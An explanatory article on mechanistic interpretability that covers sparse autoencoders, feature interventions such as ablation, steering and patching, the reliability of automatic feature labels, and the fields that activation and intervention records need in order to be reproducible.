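# Recording feature interventions in neural networks, and how far automatic feature labels can be trusted

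## Activations, features, interventions and labels

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Researchers record a network's internal values while it processes text, change some of them, and measure how this affects its behaviour. They have far better access to a network than neuroscientists have to a brain. According to Anthropic's announcement *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, an experimenter can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate neurons, and try any input. Interpreting the recorded values is harder. A large model produces so many of them that researchers now use other language models to describe them in short phrases, which can be wrong in several ways.

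### The residual stream and the neuron

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector: 896 numbers in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, 2,048 in the larger Qwen2.5-3B. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector; each computes an update and adds it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as two additions, which look like this once the layer indices and normalisation steps are left out:

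h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The running vector h is called the residual stream. Each layer only adds to it, so h is always the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

The MLP computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices, b₁ and b₂ are vectors, and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The vector σ(W₁h + b₁) is usually much longer than h, and each entry is the activation of one neuron. Neurons are natural units to study because σ acts on each entry separately. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so a concept there may lie along any direction.

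Early work gave some hope that single neurons would be interpretable. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) described a network trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron held "almost all of the sentiment signal". But some neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Anthropic's example is a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

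The usual explanation for why a neuron mixes concepts is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions, so that each neuron takes part in many of them. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* rightly distinguishes this explanation from the observation that neurons mix concepts, and gives three other possible causes. One is that the network's features are perpendicular to each other but do not line up with the neurons. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and some recent work finds neurons easier to interpret than it suggests.

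### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts lie along directions that no single neuron matches, researchers need a way to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns them from recorded activations, with no human labelling. In the notation of Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, it works on an activation vector h as follows:

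- An encoder computes a code z = f(h), a long list of numbers of which nearly all are zero.
- A decoder rebuilds the vector as b + Dz, where b is a fixed offset and D is the dictionary, a matrix with one column per feature.
- What the decoder misses is the error, e = h − b − Dz.

The entry zᵢ is the activation of feature i, and column i of D is that feature's direction. Training makes the squared length of e small while keeping z sparse, either by penalizing the size of z or by setting a fixed limit on how many entries can be nonzero.

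For example, suppose h has two dimensions and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with offset b = (0.5, 0.5). Suppose also that the third direction belongs to a feature that is active on praise, and that the text "I loved this film" produces h = (2.1, 1.8). The encoder subtracts b to get (1.6, 1.3), then takes the dot product with each direction to get 1.6, 1.3 and 2.0. It keeps only the largest, so z = (0, 0, 2). The reconstruction is (0.5, 0.5) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.7, 2.1), and the error is (0.4, −0.3). The first two directions also gave sizeable dot products because three directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular, but the limit of one active feature removes them from z.

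Real dictionaries are larger in both respects. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer, and Anthropic's summary of that work, also titled *Towards monosemanticity*, reports more than 4,000 features from 512 neurons. The same autumn, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that SAE features scored better on an automatic interpretability test than the output of comparable methods. However, a low reconstruction error does not prove that the dictionary has found the concepts the network uses, because different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations about equally well.

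### Four ways to change a feature

An intervention replaces h with an edited vector h′ and lets the rest of the computation run. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend the form h′ = h + D(z′ − z), where z′ is the edited code, because it changes the chosen feature and leaves the error e in place. With the praise feature from the toy case, whose activation is 2:

- Ablation removes the feature by setting its activation to zero, which gives h′ = (0.9, 0.2).
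- Clamping holds the activation at a chosen value, say 5, whatever the text, which gives h′ = (3.9, 4.2).
- Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction, say 4 times (0.6, 0.8), on top of whatever is already there, which gives h′ = (4.5, 5.0).
- Patching swaps in the activation that the same feature had on another text, say 0.5 on "I hated this film", which gives h′ = (1.2, 0.6).

An experimenter who ablates the feature by passing on only the reconstruction b + Dz′ gets (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0.9, 0.2). The difference is the discarded error, and any change in behaviour it causes is unrelated to praise. Researchers also ablate by setting the feature to an average value instead of zero. If they have a direction but no SAE, they can remove the component of h along that direction.

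In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) carried out three of these interventions on a real sentiment direction. Without an SAE, they derived candidate directions from a few dozen positive and negative adjectives in a template film review, then tested those directions in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models.

For patching, they paired review phrases of opposite sentiment and exchanged only the activations' component along the sentiment direction, at one layer. Their best direction reversed the answer of a Pythia model in 53.5% of cases, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. For ablation, they removed the direction at every token and every layer of a larger Pythia model, using reviews that the model had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, while removing random directions changed it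 by less than one point. The random directions are controls that show how much damage any edit of that kind does, and the 38-point drop would be hard to interpret without them. For steering, they subtracted growing multiples of the direction while a model continued a very positive review, and the continuations became steadily more negative but stayed coherent.

### Why language models write the labels

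Tigges and colleagues knew which concept they were looking for. An SAE instead produces thousands of features identified only by index numbers. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) worked with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B. With a separate dictionary for each layer, the total soon reaches millions. That is too many for any team of people to read examples of each, so Paulo and colleagues used another language model, the explainer, to label them. The explainer receives short excerpts on which a feature is active, with the active tokens marked, and writes a phrase to cover them. They put the cost at $200 per million features. One label begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". A further model, the scorer, can then test how well the label predicts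 activations.

A label of this sort is input-side, meaning that it describes the text that activates the feature. Some features activate on text with no simple pattern. Paulo and colleagues found one such feature in Gemma 2 9B, which makes the model produce words related to reputation. An output-side label, which describes the feature's effect on what the model writes, suits it better.

### Four claims about one feature

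The word "feature" often brings conclusions with it. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure whose activation both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) asks less of an "interpretable feature", only that its values track the presence or absence of a single concept. The neutral usage leaves both matters to experiment: a feature is a direction or unit that researchers treat as one thing to study. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature may predict sentiment, be useful for steering sentiment, or take part in the model's own sentiment decision, and that each of these needs its own test. Labels add a further question, since a label has to belong to one feature and not to a crowd of them. For a feature with the label "positive sentiment", that makes four separate claims:

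1. The feature fires on positive text.
2. The label picks out this feature, and does not fit others equally well.
3. Changing the feature changes how the model judges or continues a review.
4. The network normally uses the feature when it judges or continues a review.

A label can describe a feature accurately without distinguishing it from others. Tigges and colleagues computed their sentiment direction by five methods. In GPT-2, the words at the extremes of each direction were positive or negative as expected between 78% and 89% of the time, so "sentiment" is a fair label for all five. The directions were similar (cosine similarities from 0.73 to 0.99), and Tigges and colleagues regard them as noisy estimates of a single direction. But in the patching test on real reviews, the direction from one method reversed 53.5% of answers and the direction from another only 12.3%, a difference that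 the label "sentiment" doesn't capture. The problem is worse with an SAE dictionary, which may hold separate features for praise of films, gratitude and joy, all of them active on positive text.

Even when a label picks out a single unit, changing that unit may have little effect. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed the sentiment neuron from the inputs of a classifier that used the network's neurons to detect sentiment. The classifier did almost as well as before, and sometimes better. A hundred randomly chosen neurons also did better than the sentiment neuron alone, so the other neurons carried enough of the signal to detect sentiment without it. Because the test used a classifier added to the network, it does not show how much the network's own predictions depended on the neuron.

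The question that experiments most often leave open is whether a model normally uses a direction that has an effect when steered. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, extracted directions for eight emotions, such as joy and anger, from two Qwen2.5 models. In the smaller model, a simple classifier given only a tweet's scores on the eight directions told positive from negative tweets with 88.66% accuracy. They then combined the eight into one direction running from negative to positive emotion, filtered out a pattern common to neutral text, and steered with it. At their strongest setting on tweets, this moved the smaller model's preference for answering "positive" over "negative" by 0.393 (in log-probability), compared with 0.187 for the most effective of 50 random directions and 0.112 for the unfiltered version of the same direction.

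Changing the filtered direction therefore changes the judgement, but Khan and colleagues do not conclude that the models normally rely on it, and their ablation results support that caution. Removing the space spanned by the unfiltered emotion directions reduced accuracy on tweets by 2.39 percentage points more than removing an equally large random space in the smaller model, and by 1.10 points more in the larger one. On film reviews the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The emotion directions together also cover 41% to 67% of an ordinary sentiment direction, so the effect may not be specific to emotion at all.

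*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) makes a stronger claim about a similar direction. In three Llama and Qwen models, removing it lowered the accuracy of a sentiment classifier that the experimenters had trained on activations from the layer they edited, while removing random directions did not. The paper takes this difference as evidence that the direction is "doing the work", though it claims only that removal degrades the readout. The result shows that the classifier depends on the direction, but not whether the model does.

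An intervention can even succeed by a route that the network never takes. Lamsiyah and colleagues, following an argument by Makelov and colleagues, give an example in which a model's activations are three numbers, (h₁, h₂, h₃), and its output is h₂ + h₃. The first number varies with the input, but nothing later in the model depends on it. The second could change the output but is always zero in practice, so the third alone determines the output. A positive review gives (2, 0, 1), with output 1, and a neutral one gives (0, 0, 0), with output 0. Patching the neutral run with the positive run's value along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the neutral vector to (1, 1, 0) and the output to 1, as if the review had been positive. The direction is active on positive text and patching it changes the answer completely, but it contributes nothing to the output in ordinary use. The patch changed the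 output by carrying information from the first number into the second, while the third stayed the same.

A network may also perform just as well after an experimenter ablates a feature it routinely uses, because a second pathway carries the same information. A null result therefore doesn't establish whether the network normally uses the feature.

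## What a record of an activation must identify

Researchers start from recorded activations when they test any claim about a feature. To check a recorded activation, another person has to run the same model on the same text and read the same number from the same place. A line such as "layer 20, feature 7064, activation 9.449" doesn't give them enough information to do that. The table adds the missing details for a real feature of Google's Gemma 2 2B, but the text and activation value are invented.

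| Field | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and revision | google/gemma-2-2b, plus the commit hash of the weights | The reader loads the chat version, or weights that have since changed |
| Layer and site | Layer 20, counting from 0; residual stream after the layer | The reader takes a vector from the wrong side of the layer |
| Tokenizer and position | Gemma 2 tokenizer with start marker; position 7, counting from 0 | The reader looks at a neighbouring token |
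| SAE and feature index | Gemma Scope, layer 20, 16k features, average of 71 active; feature 7064 | The reader finds an unrelated feature with the same number |
| Full text | "The server returned the data as JSON text" | Earlier words are missing, so the model computes something else |
| Value and number format | 9.449, float32 | The reader cannot tell rounding from a real mismatch |
| Normalisation | None; weights as published | The same place gives different numbers |

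Few of these gaps cause an error message. The reader usually gets a plausible number that belongs to something else.

### The place in the model

A layer number alone does not identify an activation, because each layer has several vectors: the residual stream before the layer, between its attention part and its MLP, and after it, plus the output of each part. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features and their labels, gives each SAE a short name, such as `8-res_fs24576-jb` for one of GPT-2's and `20-gemmascope-res-16k` for one of Gemma 2's. Both names contain a layer number and "res" for residual stream, but according to the configurations on the feature pages, the GPT-2 SAE takes the stream before layer 8 and the Gemma SAE takes it after layer 20. Code that took both from the same side of the layer would still run, because the vectors before and after a layer have the same length.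 The identifier used to load an SAE may not specify the location either. The loading instructions for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* say that it "Won't always be a hook point", meaning a named place in the model.

Researchers read activations with capture libraries, each of which standardises something different. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a library that keeps the names the model's programmers chose, so it works on any PyTorch model. These names differ between models. For example, GPT-2 keeps its layers in `transformer.h` and LLaMA in `model.layers`. The library standardises the experiment as a graph of operations that researchers can save as JSON and keep under version control. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) adds renaming to NNsight so that one name works across model families. TransformerLens has its own hook points. *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues,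 2024) standardises a short configuration that gives the layer, component and type of intervention. Researchers can share this configuration with the model, but in the paper's first example the text and token position are arguments of a later call, so researchers have to share those separately.

As a result, one vector has many names. Here is the residual stream as it leaves layer 5 of GPT-2:

| Library | Name |
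|---|---|
| nnsight | `transformer.h[5].output[0]` |
| nnterp | `layers_output[5]` |
| TransformerLens 2 | `blocks.5.hook_resid_post`, also `blocks.6.hook_resid_pre` |
| TransformerLens 3 | `blocks.5.hook_out`, also `blocks.6.hook_in` |
| pyvene | layer 5, component `block_output` |

A program that merges results by name would treat these as seven different places. Merging results from different places because they share a name is a worse mistake, because nothing looks wrong. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `attn.hook_out` twice, once as the residual stream after attention, h + Attn(h), and once as the output of attention, Attn(h). Anyone who merges records under that name needs to check which of the two each record contains.

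The record should also include the library and its version, because the same name can return something different after a software update. Before version 4.54, Hugging Face's transformers library, which most of these tools build on, returned the output of a Llama or Qwen layer as a tuple whose first item was the activations. It now returns the activations directly, so code that ends in `[0]` selects the first text of the batch instead. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many experiments. Dumas's library detected the change on the first day because it tests each model on loading, for example checking that outputs have the expected shape and that interventions change the result. Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, compared Neuronpedia's new capture software with other engines on more than 50 models and found several incorrect outputs in the others.

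### The token and its text

Token positions can be numbered inconsistently even within one paper. Wu and colleagues describe index 3 as the "3rd token" in one example and as the fourth in another. Python counts from zero, so in "The capital of Italy is" index 3 is "Italy", the fourth token. Adding a start marker also moves every token's position up by one. In the table's example, position 7 is "JSON" with the marker and "text" without it.

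Counting from the end can also identify the wrong token. When a model processes several texts at once, the software pads the shorter ones to equal length, and if it pads on the right, position −1 of a short text is padding. Storing the token strings next to the text avoids most of these errors because the reader can see which token the record refers to.

Some records cover several tokens. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, averaged a model's activations over the last 32 tokens and then ran the SAE on the average. The result generally differs from encoding each token separately and averaging afterward, because the encoder is nonlinear. If a feature's score before the ReLU step is 3 on one token and −5 on another, its activations are 3 and 0, which average 1.5. Averaging first gives a score of −1 and an activation of 0. A position field therefore has to be able to specify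 a range of tokens and how the experimenter combined their activations.

The record must include the model's input from the first token, since an activation depends on all the text before the token where it is measured. Neuronpedia lists a context size of 1,024 tokens for one Llama 3.1 SAE, but the texts used for that SAE's feature pages are 128 tokens long. Someone who puts such an excerpt back into its original document will change the text that comes before the token and may get a different activation.

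### The value

The record needs a field for normalisation, as a change of defaults in TransformerLens shows. Version 2 changed a model's weights on loading, for example by subtracting averages so that each layer's addition to the residual stream had a mean of zero. In a model like GPT-2, this leaves the predictions unchanged, because the next normalisation step subtracts the mean anyway. Larson (2026) announced in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the new loading method keeps the published weights. The old processing is still an option, which TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends for some analyses and advises against for others.

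This can change whether an SAE feature fires, as the previous section's praise feature shows. The residual vector was (2.1, 1.8), and after subtracting the offset (0.5, 0.5) its dot product with the praise direction (0.6, 0.8) was 2.0. Subtracting the vector's own mean, 1.95, before the offset gives (0.15, −0.15), and the dot product becomes −0.73. The feature no longer fires, although the model, the text and the name of the site are the same.

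Number formats matter less, but they limit how closely two values can agree. Neuronpedia lists float32 for the Gemma dictionary and bfloat16, a 16-bit format, for the Llama one. Between 8 and 16, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.0625, so 9.449 becomes 9.4375.

### Addresses for components

Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues took on the naming problem in Murano, a framework that chains recording, patching, steering and evaluation into one pipeline. As Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) explain in *MURANO*, its steps pass components to each other as Node addresses, such as `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1`:

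- `L5` is layer 5, the sixth layer.
- `self_attn` is the layer's attention part.
- `h3` is head 3. An attention part contains several heads, each of which moves information between tokens in its own way.
- `Q` is the head's query, the vector it uses to decide which tokens to take information from. `K`, `V` and `O` stand for keys, values and output.
- `@p-1` is the last token position.

Only the layer and module name are required in a Murano address. Murano converts three common aliases (`residual`, `mlp_out` and `attn_out`) to a standard form and stores any other module path as the user wrote it, so an address can still contain names specific to one model family. Most operations also reject some valid addresses. Currently, only path patching uses the projection field, and it accepts only Q, K and V.

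A Node specifies a location inside a model but has no field for the model, the text or an SAE feature, so those must come from elsewhere in the pipeline. Steps exchange data through a shared Results container, which maps names to Python objects. The name `prompts`, for example, normally maps to a batch of prompts. Before each step, Murano checks that the inputs exist and have the declared types. It does not check the type of a step's output, so an output of the wrong type can go unnoticed until a later step needs it. When saving, Murano skips any value for which it has no registered file format. It warns about skipped values, except for simple ones such as single numbers and objects it has already recorded as metadata. The model and settings are kept in the steps, not the container, so a careful user archives the pipeline code along with the saved results.

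### Rows, pages and graphs for features

An SAE feature needs a different kind of address, made of the model, the dictionary and the index. Neuronpedia puts all three in each feature's URL. *interp-lab*, an open-source toolkit that ranks features by how well they track a concept, writes the same three parts in the form `gpt2-small@6-res_scefr-ajt:650`. This is usually enough, but short dictionary names leave out details. The full path of the Gemma dictionary ends in `average_l0_71`, meaning that an average of 71 features are active per token, and the short name `20-gemmascope-res-16k` omits this. Feature 7064 would be a different direction in a second dictionary with the same layer and size but a different sparsity.

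*interp-lab*'s own files are looser. They use JSONL, which puts one JSON object on each line. A feature row describes a feature in general, with its label, example texts and a few numbers from its direction. An activation row describes one prompt or token:

- `model`, `prompt_id` and `text`
- `criterion_score`, which states how well the text fits the concept under study
- `features`, a list in which each entry has a `feature_id` (for example `L18:F104921`), an `activation` (0.92), a label, a layer and part of the feature's direction

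The example row has no field for revision, tokenizer, position or SAE release. A reader can't tell whether 0.92 is the feature's value on the last token, its highest value in the prompt or an average. The partial direction helps a little, because a reader who suspects the wrong dictionary can compare the numbers. Copying the label into every row is less helpful, because labels change. Neuronpedia shows three labels for Gemma feature 7064, each from a different language model, including "Inside JSON responses" and "structured response data". *interp-lab* has a separate row type for interventions, and its run manifests fill some of these gaps by recording the tool's version and hashes of the input files.

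Neuronpedia keeps far more evidence for each feature. For feature 5426 of the GPT-2 dictionary, the page gives the label and the model that wrote it, the SAE's path, the site, the dataset, the number format, and the output tokens that the feature promotes most ("endpoint" comes first). It also lists the feature as active on 0.013% of tokens. If that figure comes from the page's 24,576 texts of 128 tokens, the feature fired about 400 times. But the page shows "No Known Activations" in place of examples, so a visitor cannot compare the label with any text.

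Other records cover many features at once. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is a library that finds which features contributed to one prediction. Its features come from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. The library produces a graph with nodes for the input tokens, the active features, the parts of the MLP outputs that the transcoders failed to reproduce, and the likely next tokens. Each link gives the direct effect of one node on another.

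Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* gives the format for uploading such graphs. It requires the prompt both as plain text and split into tokens, which removes most ambiguity about token positions. It also requires a label field for every node, but the activation and the name of the transcoder set are optional, and there is no field for the model's revision. A file can therefore pass validation with a label for every feature but no activations and nothing to identify the transcoder set.

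Numbers in these graphs need care. The node `0_253_1` means layer 0, feature 253, position 1. The library's intervention command takes layer, position and feature in that order, so `(8, 3, 3829, 5.0)` sets feature 3829 at position 3 of layer 8 to 5. Graphs that link to Neuronpedia's feature pages must also pack the layer l and the index i into one number:

(l + i)(l + i + 1)/2 + i

Feature 1234 of layer 15 becomes the packed number 1249 × 1250/2 + 1234 = 781,859. Someone who mistook the plain index 1234 for a packed number would unpack it as feature 9 of layer 40.

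Of these formats, only Neuronpedia's is widely used. The website holds more than five terabytes of activations, labels and metadata, with releases from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, and circuit-tracer uses it to publish graphs. Murano and *interp-lab* are small projects, and there is no sign yet that other groups store their results in either format. Neuronpedia also uses TransformerLens's hook names to identify the sites of its GPT-2, Gemma and Llama dictionaries. Version 3 of TransformerLens replaces names like `hook_resid_post` with `hook_out`, and Larson lists removing the old names as a candidate change for version 4. Because the names may not be permanent, it is safer to write a description such as "residual stream after layer 20" next to the code name.

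### How much to store

Whether to save whole activation vectors or only the active features is largely a question of disk space. Gemma 2 2B has a residual stream of 2,304 numbers, and its 16k dictionary has 16,384 features, of which 71 are active on an average token. With two bytes per number, one layer costs:

| What is stored | Bytes per token | For a billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The residual vector | 2,304 × 2 = 4,608 | 4.6 TB |
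| The full SAE code, zeros included | 16,384 × 2 = 32,768 | 32.8 TB |
| The active features, as index and value | 71 × 4 = 284 | 0.28 TB |
| The active features, as *interp-lab* entries | 71 × 145 ≈ 10,300 | 10.3 TB |
| Token numbers only, at 4 bytes each | 4 | 0.004 TB |

A sparse code is about 16 times smaller than the vector it describes if the file omits the zeros and uses a compact format. The same code takes more than twice the space of the vector when stored as readable JSON with a label and part of the direction in each entry (about 145 bytes per entry in *interp-lab*'s example). Readable JSON is therefore practical for a few thousand prompts but not for a billion tokens.

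Storing only the code saves space but omits the SAE's error, so nobody can later recover the original vector or run a better SAE on it. Keeping only the text takes the least space and in principle loses nothing, but the reader must be able to rebuild the exact model and software, which requires recording every field in the first table.

Large projects do store whole vectors, at least temporarily. The interpretability company Goodfire trained an SAE on the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 Thinking. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* reports that one layer's activations on 3 billion tokens took up about 33 TB after compression, or 11 kB per token. The software that runs such models joins tokens from unrelated texts into one long batch and cuts long texts into chunks, which makes it hard to track which text a vector came from. Goodfire therefore saved a sequence ID, token offset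 and chunk index with the activations. Without these, the activations could still be used to train an SAE, but nobody could look up what a feature responds to.

### The bias of keeping only the strongest examples

Many tools save space by keeping only the texts on which a feature is most active. *interp-lab* does this when it builds its reports. Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 tokens, 350 in passages of praise and 650 in sarcastic complaints. If the 50 strongest activations all fall on praise, a record of the top 20 contains only praise. The feature then seems to detect praise alone, although praise accounts for only 35% of the tokens it fires on. The record also omits texts on which the feature does not fire, so readers cannot tell how much praise it misses.

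A better record samples the whole range of activation strengths. Hanna and colleagues describe the usual method, which sorts a feature's activations into bins by strength and shows random texts from each, although they consider the top bin the most informative. Neuronpedia's format for feature details follows this layout and includes an activation for every token of each example. But it has no field for the number of activations in each bin, so a reader cannot work out what share of the feature's activity each bin represents.

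Shortening the list of features, rather than the list of texts, creates a related ambiguity. *interp-lab* has an option to save only the top few features for each prompt, which keeps large files manageable. A feature missing from a prompt's list may have been inactive, or active but too weak to be included. Stating the cut-off at least lets the reader put an upper limit on the missing values.

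## What a record of an intervention must contain

An activation record describes one run of a model. An intervention record describes two runs on the same input, one with the edit and one without, and its central number is the difference between them. If m is a measure of behaviour, such as the probability that the model answers "positive", the effect of an edit on input x is

effect(x) = m(x, with the edit) − m(x, without it)

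The average effect over a set of inputs is the mean of these differences. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, subtract in the opposite order, taking the value before the edit minus the value after, so anyone who merges results needs each study's formula as well as its numbers.

A useful record also keeps one row per input and edit, because positive and negative effects can cancel out in an average. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) edited single SAE features in two small Gemma 3 models that were answering multiple-choice questions. They measured the margin, which is the logit of the correct letter minus the highest logit of any wrong letter. When they edited a feature on the tokens of the question, the margin changed by +0.002 on average, but the average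 absolute change was 0.158, because the edits raised the margin in some runs and lowered it in others.

### The fields

The experiment by Nourbakhsh and colleagues shows what each field can hold:

| Field | What they used |
|---|---|
| Operator | Set the feature to zero, set it to a mean, or add to its current value |
| Target | One feature of a Gemma Scope 2 SAE on the residual stream, at a stated layer |
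| Strength and unit | For additions: 1, 2 or 4 standard deviations of the feature's activation |
| Positions | The last prompt token, every token of the question, or every token of the options |
| Replacement source | For the mean: other prompts with the same dataset, model and SAE |
| Prompt | Up to ten test prompts on which the feature is most active, with template and answer order |
| Seed and decoding | Not needed, because they read the scores for the next token and sample nothing |
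| Behaviour measure | The margin, plus the probabilities of the answer letters |
| Baseline | The same prompt with no edit |
| Result | The change in each measure, and whether the answer changed |
| Side effect | Right answers that became wrong |
| Control | The same edits on five randomly chosen active features |

These ten prompts are the ones that activate the feature most strongly, so the average effect across them may overstate what the feature does on a typical prompt.

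"Set to the mean" is an incomplete description of an edit because it leaves out how the mean is calculated and which tokens are changed. Here, the mean is the feature's highest activation in the span, averaged over prompts, and the edit writes this value to every token of the span. Suppose a feature has activations 0, 0, 6, 0 on a four-token question, and its highest activation averages 2 over all prompts. The edit changes the activations to 2, 2, 2, 2. This lowers the feature on one token but adds it on the other three, raising the total from 6 to 8, which a reader who took "mean" for a mild form of ablation would not expect.

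In patching, the replacement values come from another text. Zhang and colleagues copied feature values between two sentences, one of which calls for "is" and the other for "are". They edited only the positions that line up in both sentences, excluding the start marker and the last prompt token. A record of this experiment must therefore include both sentences and the list of edited positions.

For some models, the record must state when the edit was applied as well as where. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) edited transcoder features in FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator that turns noise into a picture in four steps. Suppressing a group of cat features during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, but the same edit during the last two steps removed it from none of 36. For a language model, the record must state whether the edit covers only the prompt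 or also each token the model generates.

A record must include the seed whenever a model samples, because two runs with different seeds will differ even without an edit. Mazur and colleagues paired each edited image with an unedited one from the same seed, so both started from the same noise. They also needed several seeds for each prompt. In one example, their edit turned a red apple blue on three of five seeds, so a record of a single seed could have shown either a success or a failure.

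A record that includes a success rate must also include the baseline rate without the intervention. The same team amplified features for emptiness on prompts that ask for a room without a cat, which the generator tends to get wrong. The cat was missing from 12.5% of the edited images and 8.75% of the unedited ones, a difference of three images in 80.

### Reading one published row

*interp-lab*'s documentation includes a sample intervention row for ablating feature `L18:F104921` on the prompt `eval-1`. The criterion is that the model is aware of being evaluated. The score is 0.92 at baseline and 0.31 after ablation, so the effect is 0.31 − 0.92 = −0.61. The side-effect score is 0.04.

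The toolkit uses the operator's name to interpret this number. It counts a falling score as evidence that the feature promotes the criterion if the operator is `ablate`, `suppress` or `clamp_down`, and a rising score if the operator is `amplify`, `steer`, `patch` or `clamp`. By this rule, the sample row supports the claim that the feature promotes the criterion.

The rule fails when the operator's name doesn't match the direction of the change. In the first section's example, patching replaced the praise feature's activation of 2 with 0.5 from a negative review. If the feature promotes positive answers, their score should fall, yet the rule would count a fall after `patch` as evidence against the feature. Storing the activation before and after the edit solves this, because the reader can see whether the activation rose or fell.

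The sample row also lacks the positions, the replacement value and the unit of the score. Its side-effect score of 0.04 is hard to interpret too. *interp-lab*'s exporters estimate side effects on prompts that do not fit the criterion, but the row does not identify those prompts or give their baseline. If 0.04 is a change in score, the ablation moved the target behaviour about 15 times as much as the unrelated behaviour. If it is the score itself, readers need the baseline to work out how much the ablation changed it.

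The unit matters most when the score is a probability. A probability of 0.92 means odds of 0.92/0.08 = 11.5 to 1, and 0.31 means odds of about 0.45 to 1, so the ablation divided the odds by about 25.6. In log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, this is a shift of −3.24. The same shift gives very different effects from other starting points:

| Baseline probability | After a log-odds shift of −3.24 | Effect |
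|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.79 | −0.20 |
| 0.92 | 0.31 | −0.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.04 | −0.46 |
| 0.05 | 0.002 | −0.05 |

Someone who compared only the effects would conclude that the feature matters three times as much on the second prompt as on the first. But if the score is a judge's rating of a text, log-odds have no clear meaning and the plain difference is the better summary. Readers can choose between the two measures only if the record states what the score measures. *interp-lab* has an optional metadata entry for this, with the tokens whose probability makes up the score, and its reports warn about baseline scores that are saturated or close to zero.

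Controls determine how much of the −0.61 belongs to this feature. *interp-lab* keeps control rows in the same file and marks them with types such as `random_feature`, `matched_frequency` and `placebo`. A matched-frequency control edits another feature that fires about as often. A natural placebo is to write the feature's own value back, so that no feature changes. The two sets of control scores below are invented:

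| Edit | Score with harmless controls | Score with harmful controls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Ablate the feature | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Ablate a random feature | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Ablate a feature that fires as often | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Placebo | 0.92 | 0.60 |

In the middle column, nearly the whole drop is specific to the feature. In the right-hand column, ablating another feature of the same frequency lowers the score by 0.54, so only 0.07 of the drop is specific to this feature. The placebo alone lowers the score by 0.32, so the procedure damages the model before it changes any feature.

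Changing random active features as a control can produce much of the effect of changing the selected ones. In edits to the question and options, the features that Nourbakhsh and colleagues selected moved the margin by 0.187 on average, and random active features moved it by 0.146. At the last prompt token, the random features had the larger effect, 0.237 compared with 0.154.

Control features should also match the tested features in how often they are active. Features chosen by an adapted version of HalluSAE, a method for detecting hallucinations, moved the margin by 1.76, far more than the random features did. But they were active about 58% of the time, compared with about 0.13% for the random ones. Only a matched control could separate the effect of what they represent from that of how often they fire.

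### Keeping the SAE's error

A placebo can change the score if the experimenter writes the SAE's reconstruction back into the model. The edit from the first section, h′ = h + D(z′ − z), avoids this. The original vector is h = b + Dz + e, and the edited vector keeps the same offset b and error e, so h′ = b + Dz′ + e. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives h′ − h = D(z′ − z).

The experimenter never has to compute the error. If z′ equals z, then h′ equals h exactly, so a placebo has no effect. The formula also covers scaling, because multiplying feature i by α adds (α − 1)zᵢ times the feature's direction. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) uses this form for models that control robots.

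The toy example from the first section shows what happens without this precaution. Suppose the later layers compute a preference for "positive" equal to 2h₁ − h₂:

| Vector passed on | Value | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (2.1, 1.8) | 2.4 |
| Feature ablated, error kept | (0.9, 0.2) | 1.6 |
| Reconstruction, nothing edited | (1.7, 2.1) | 1.3 |
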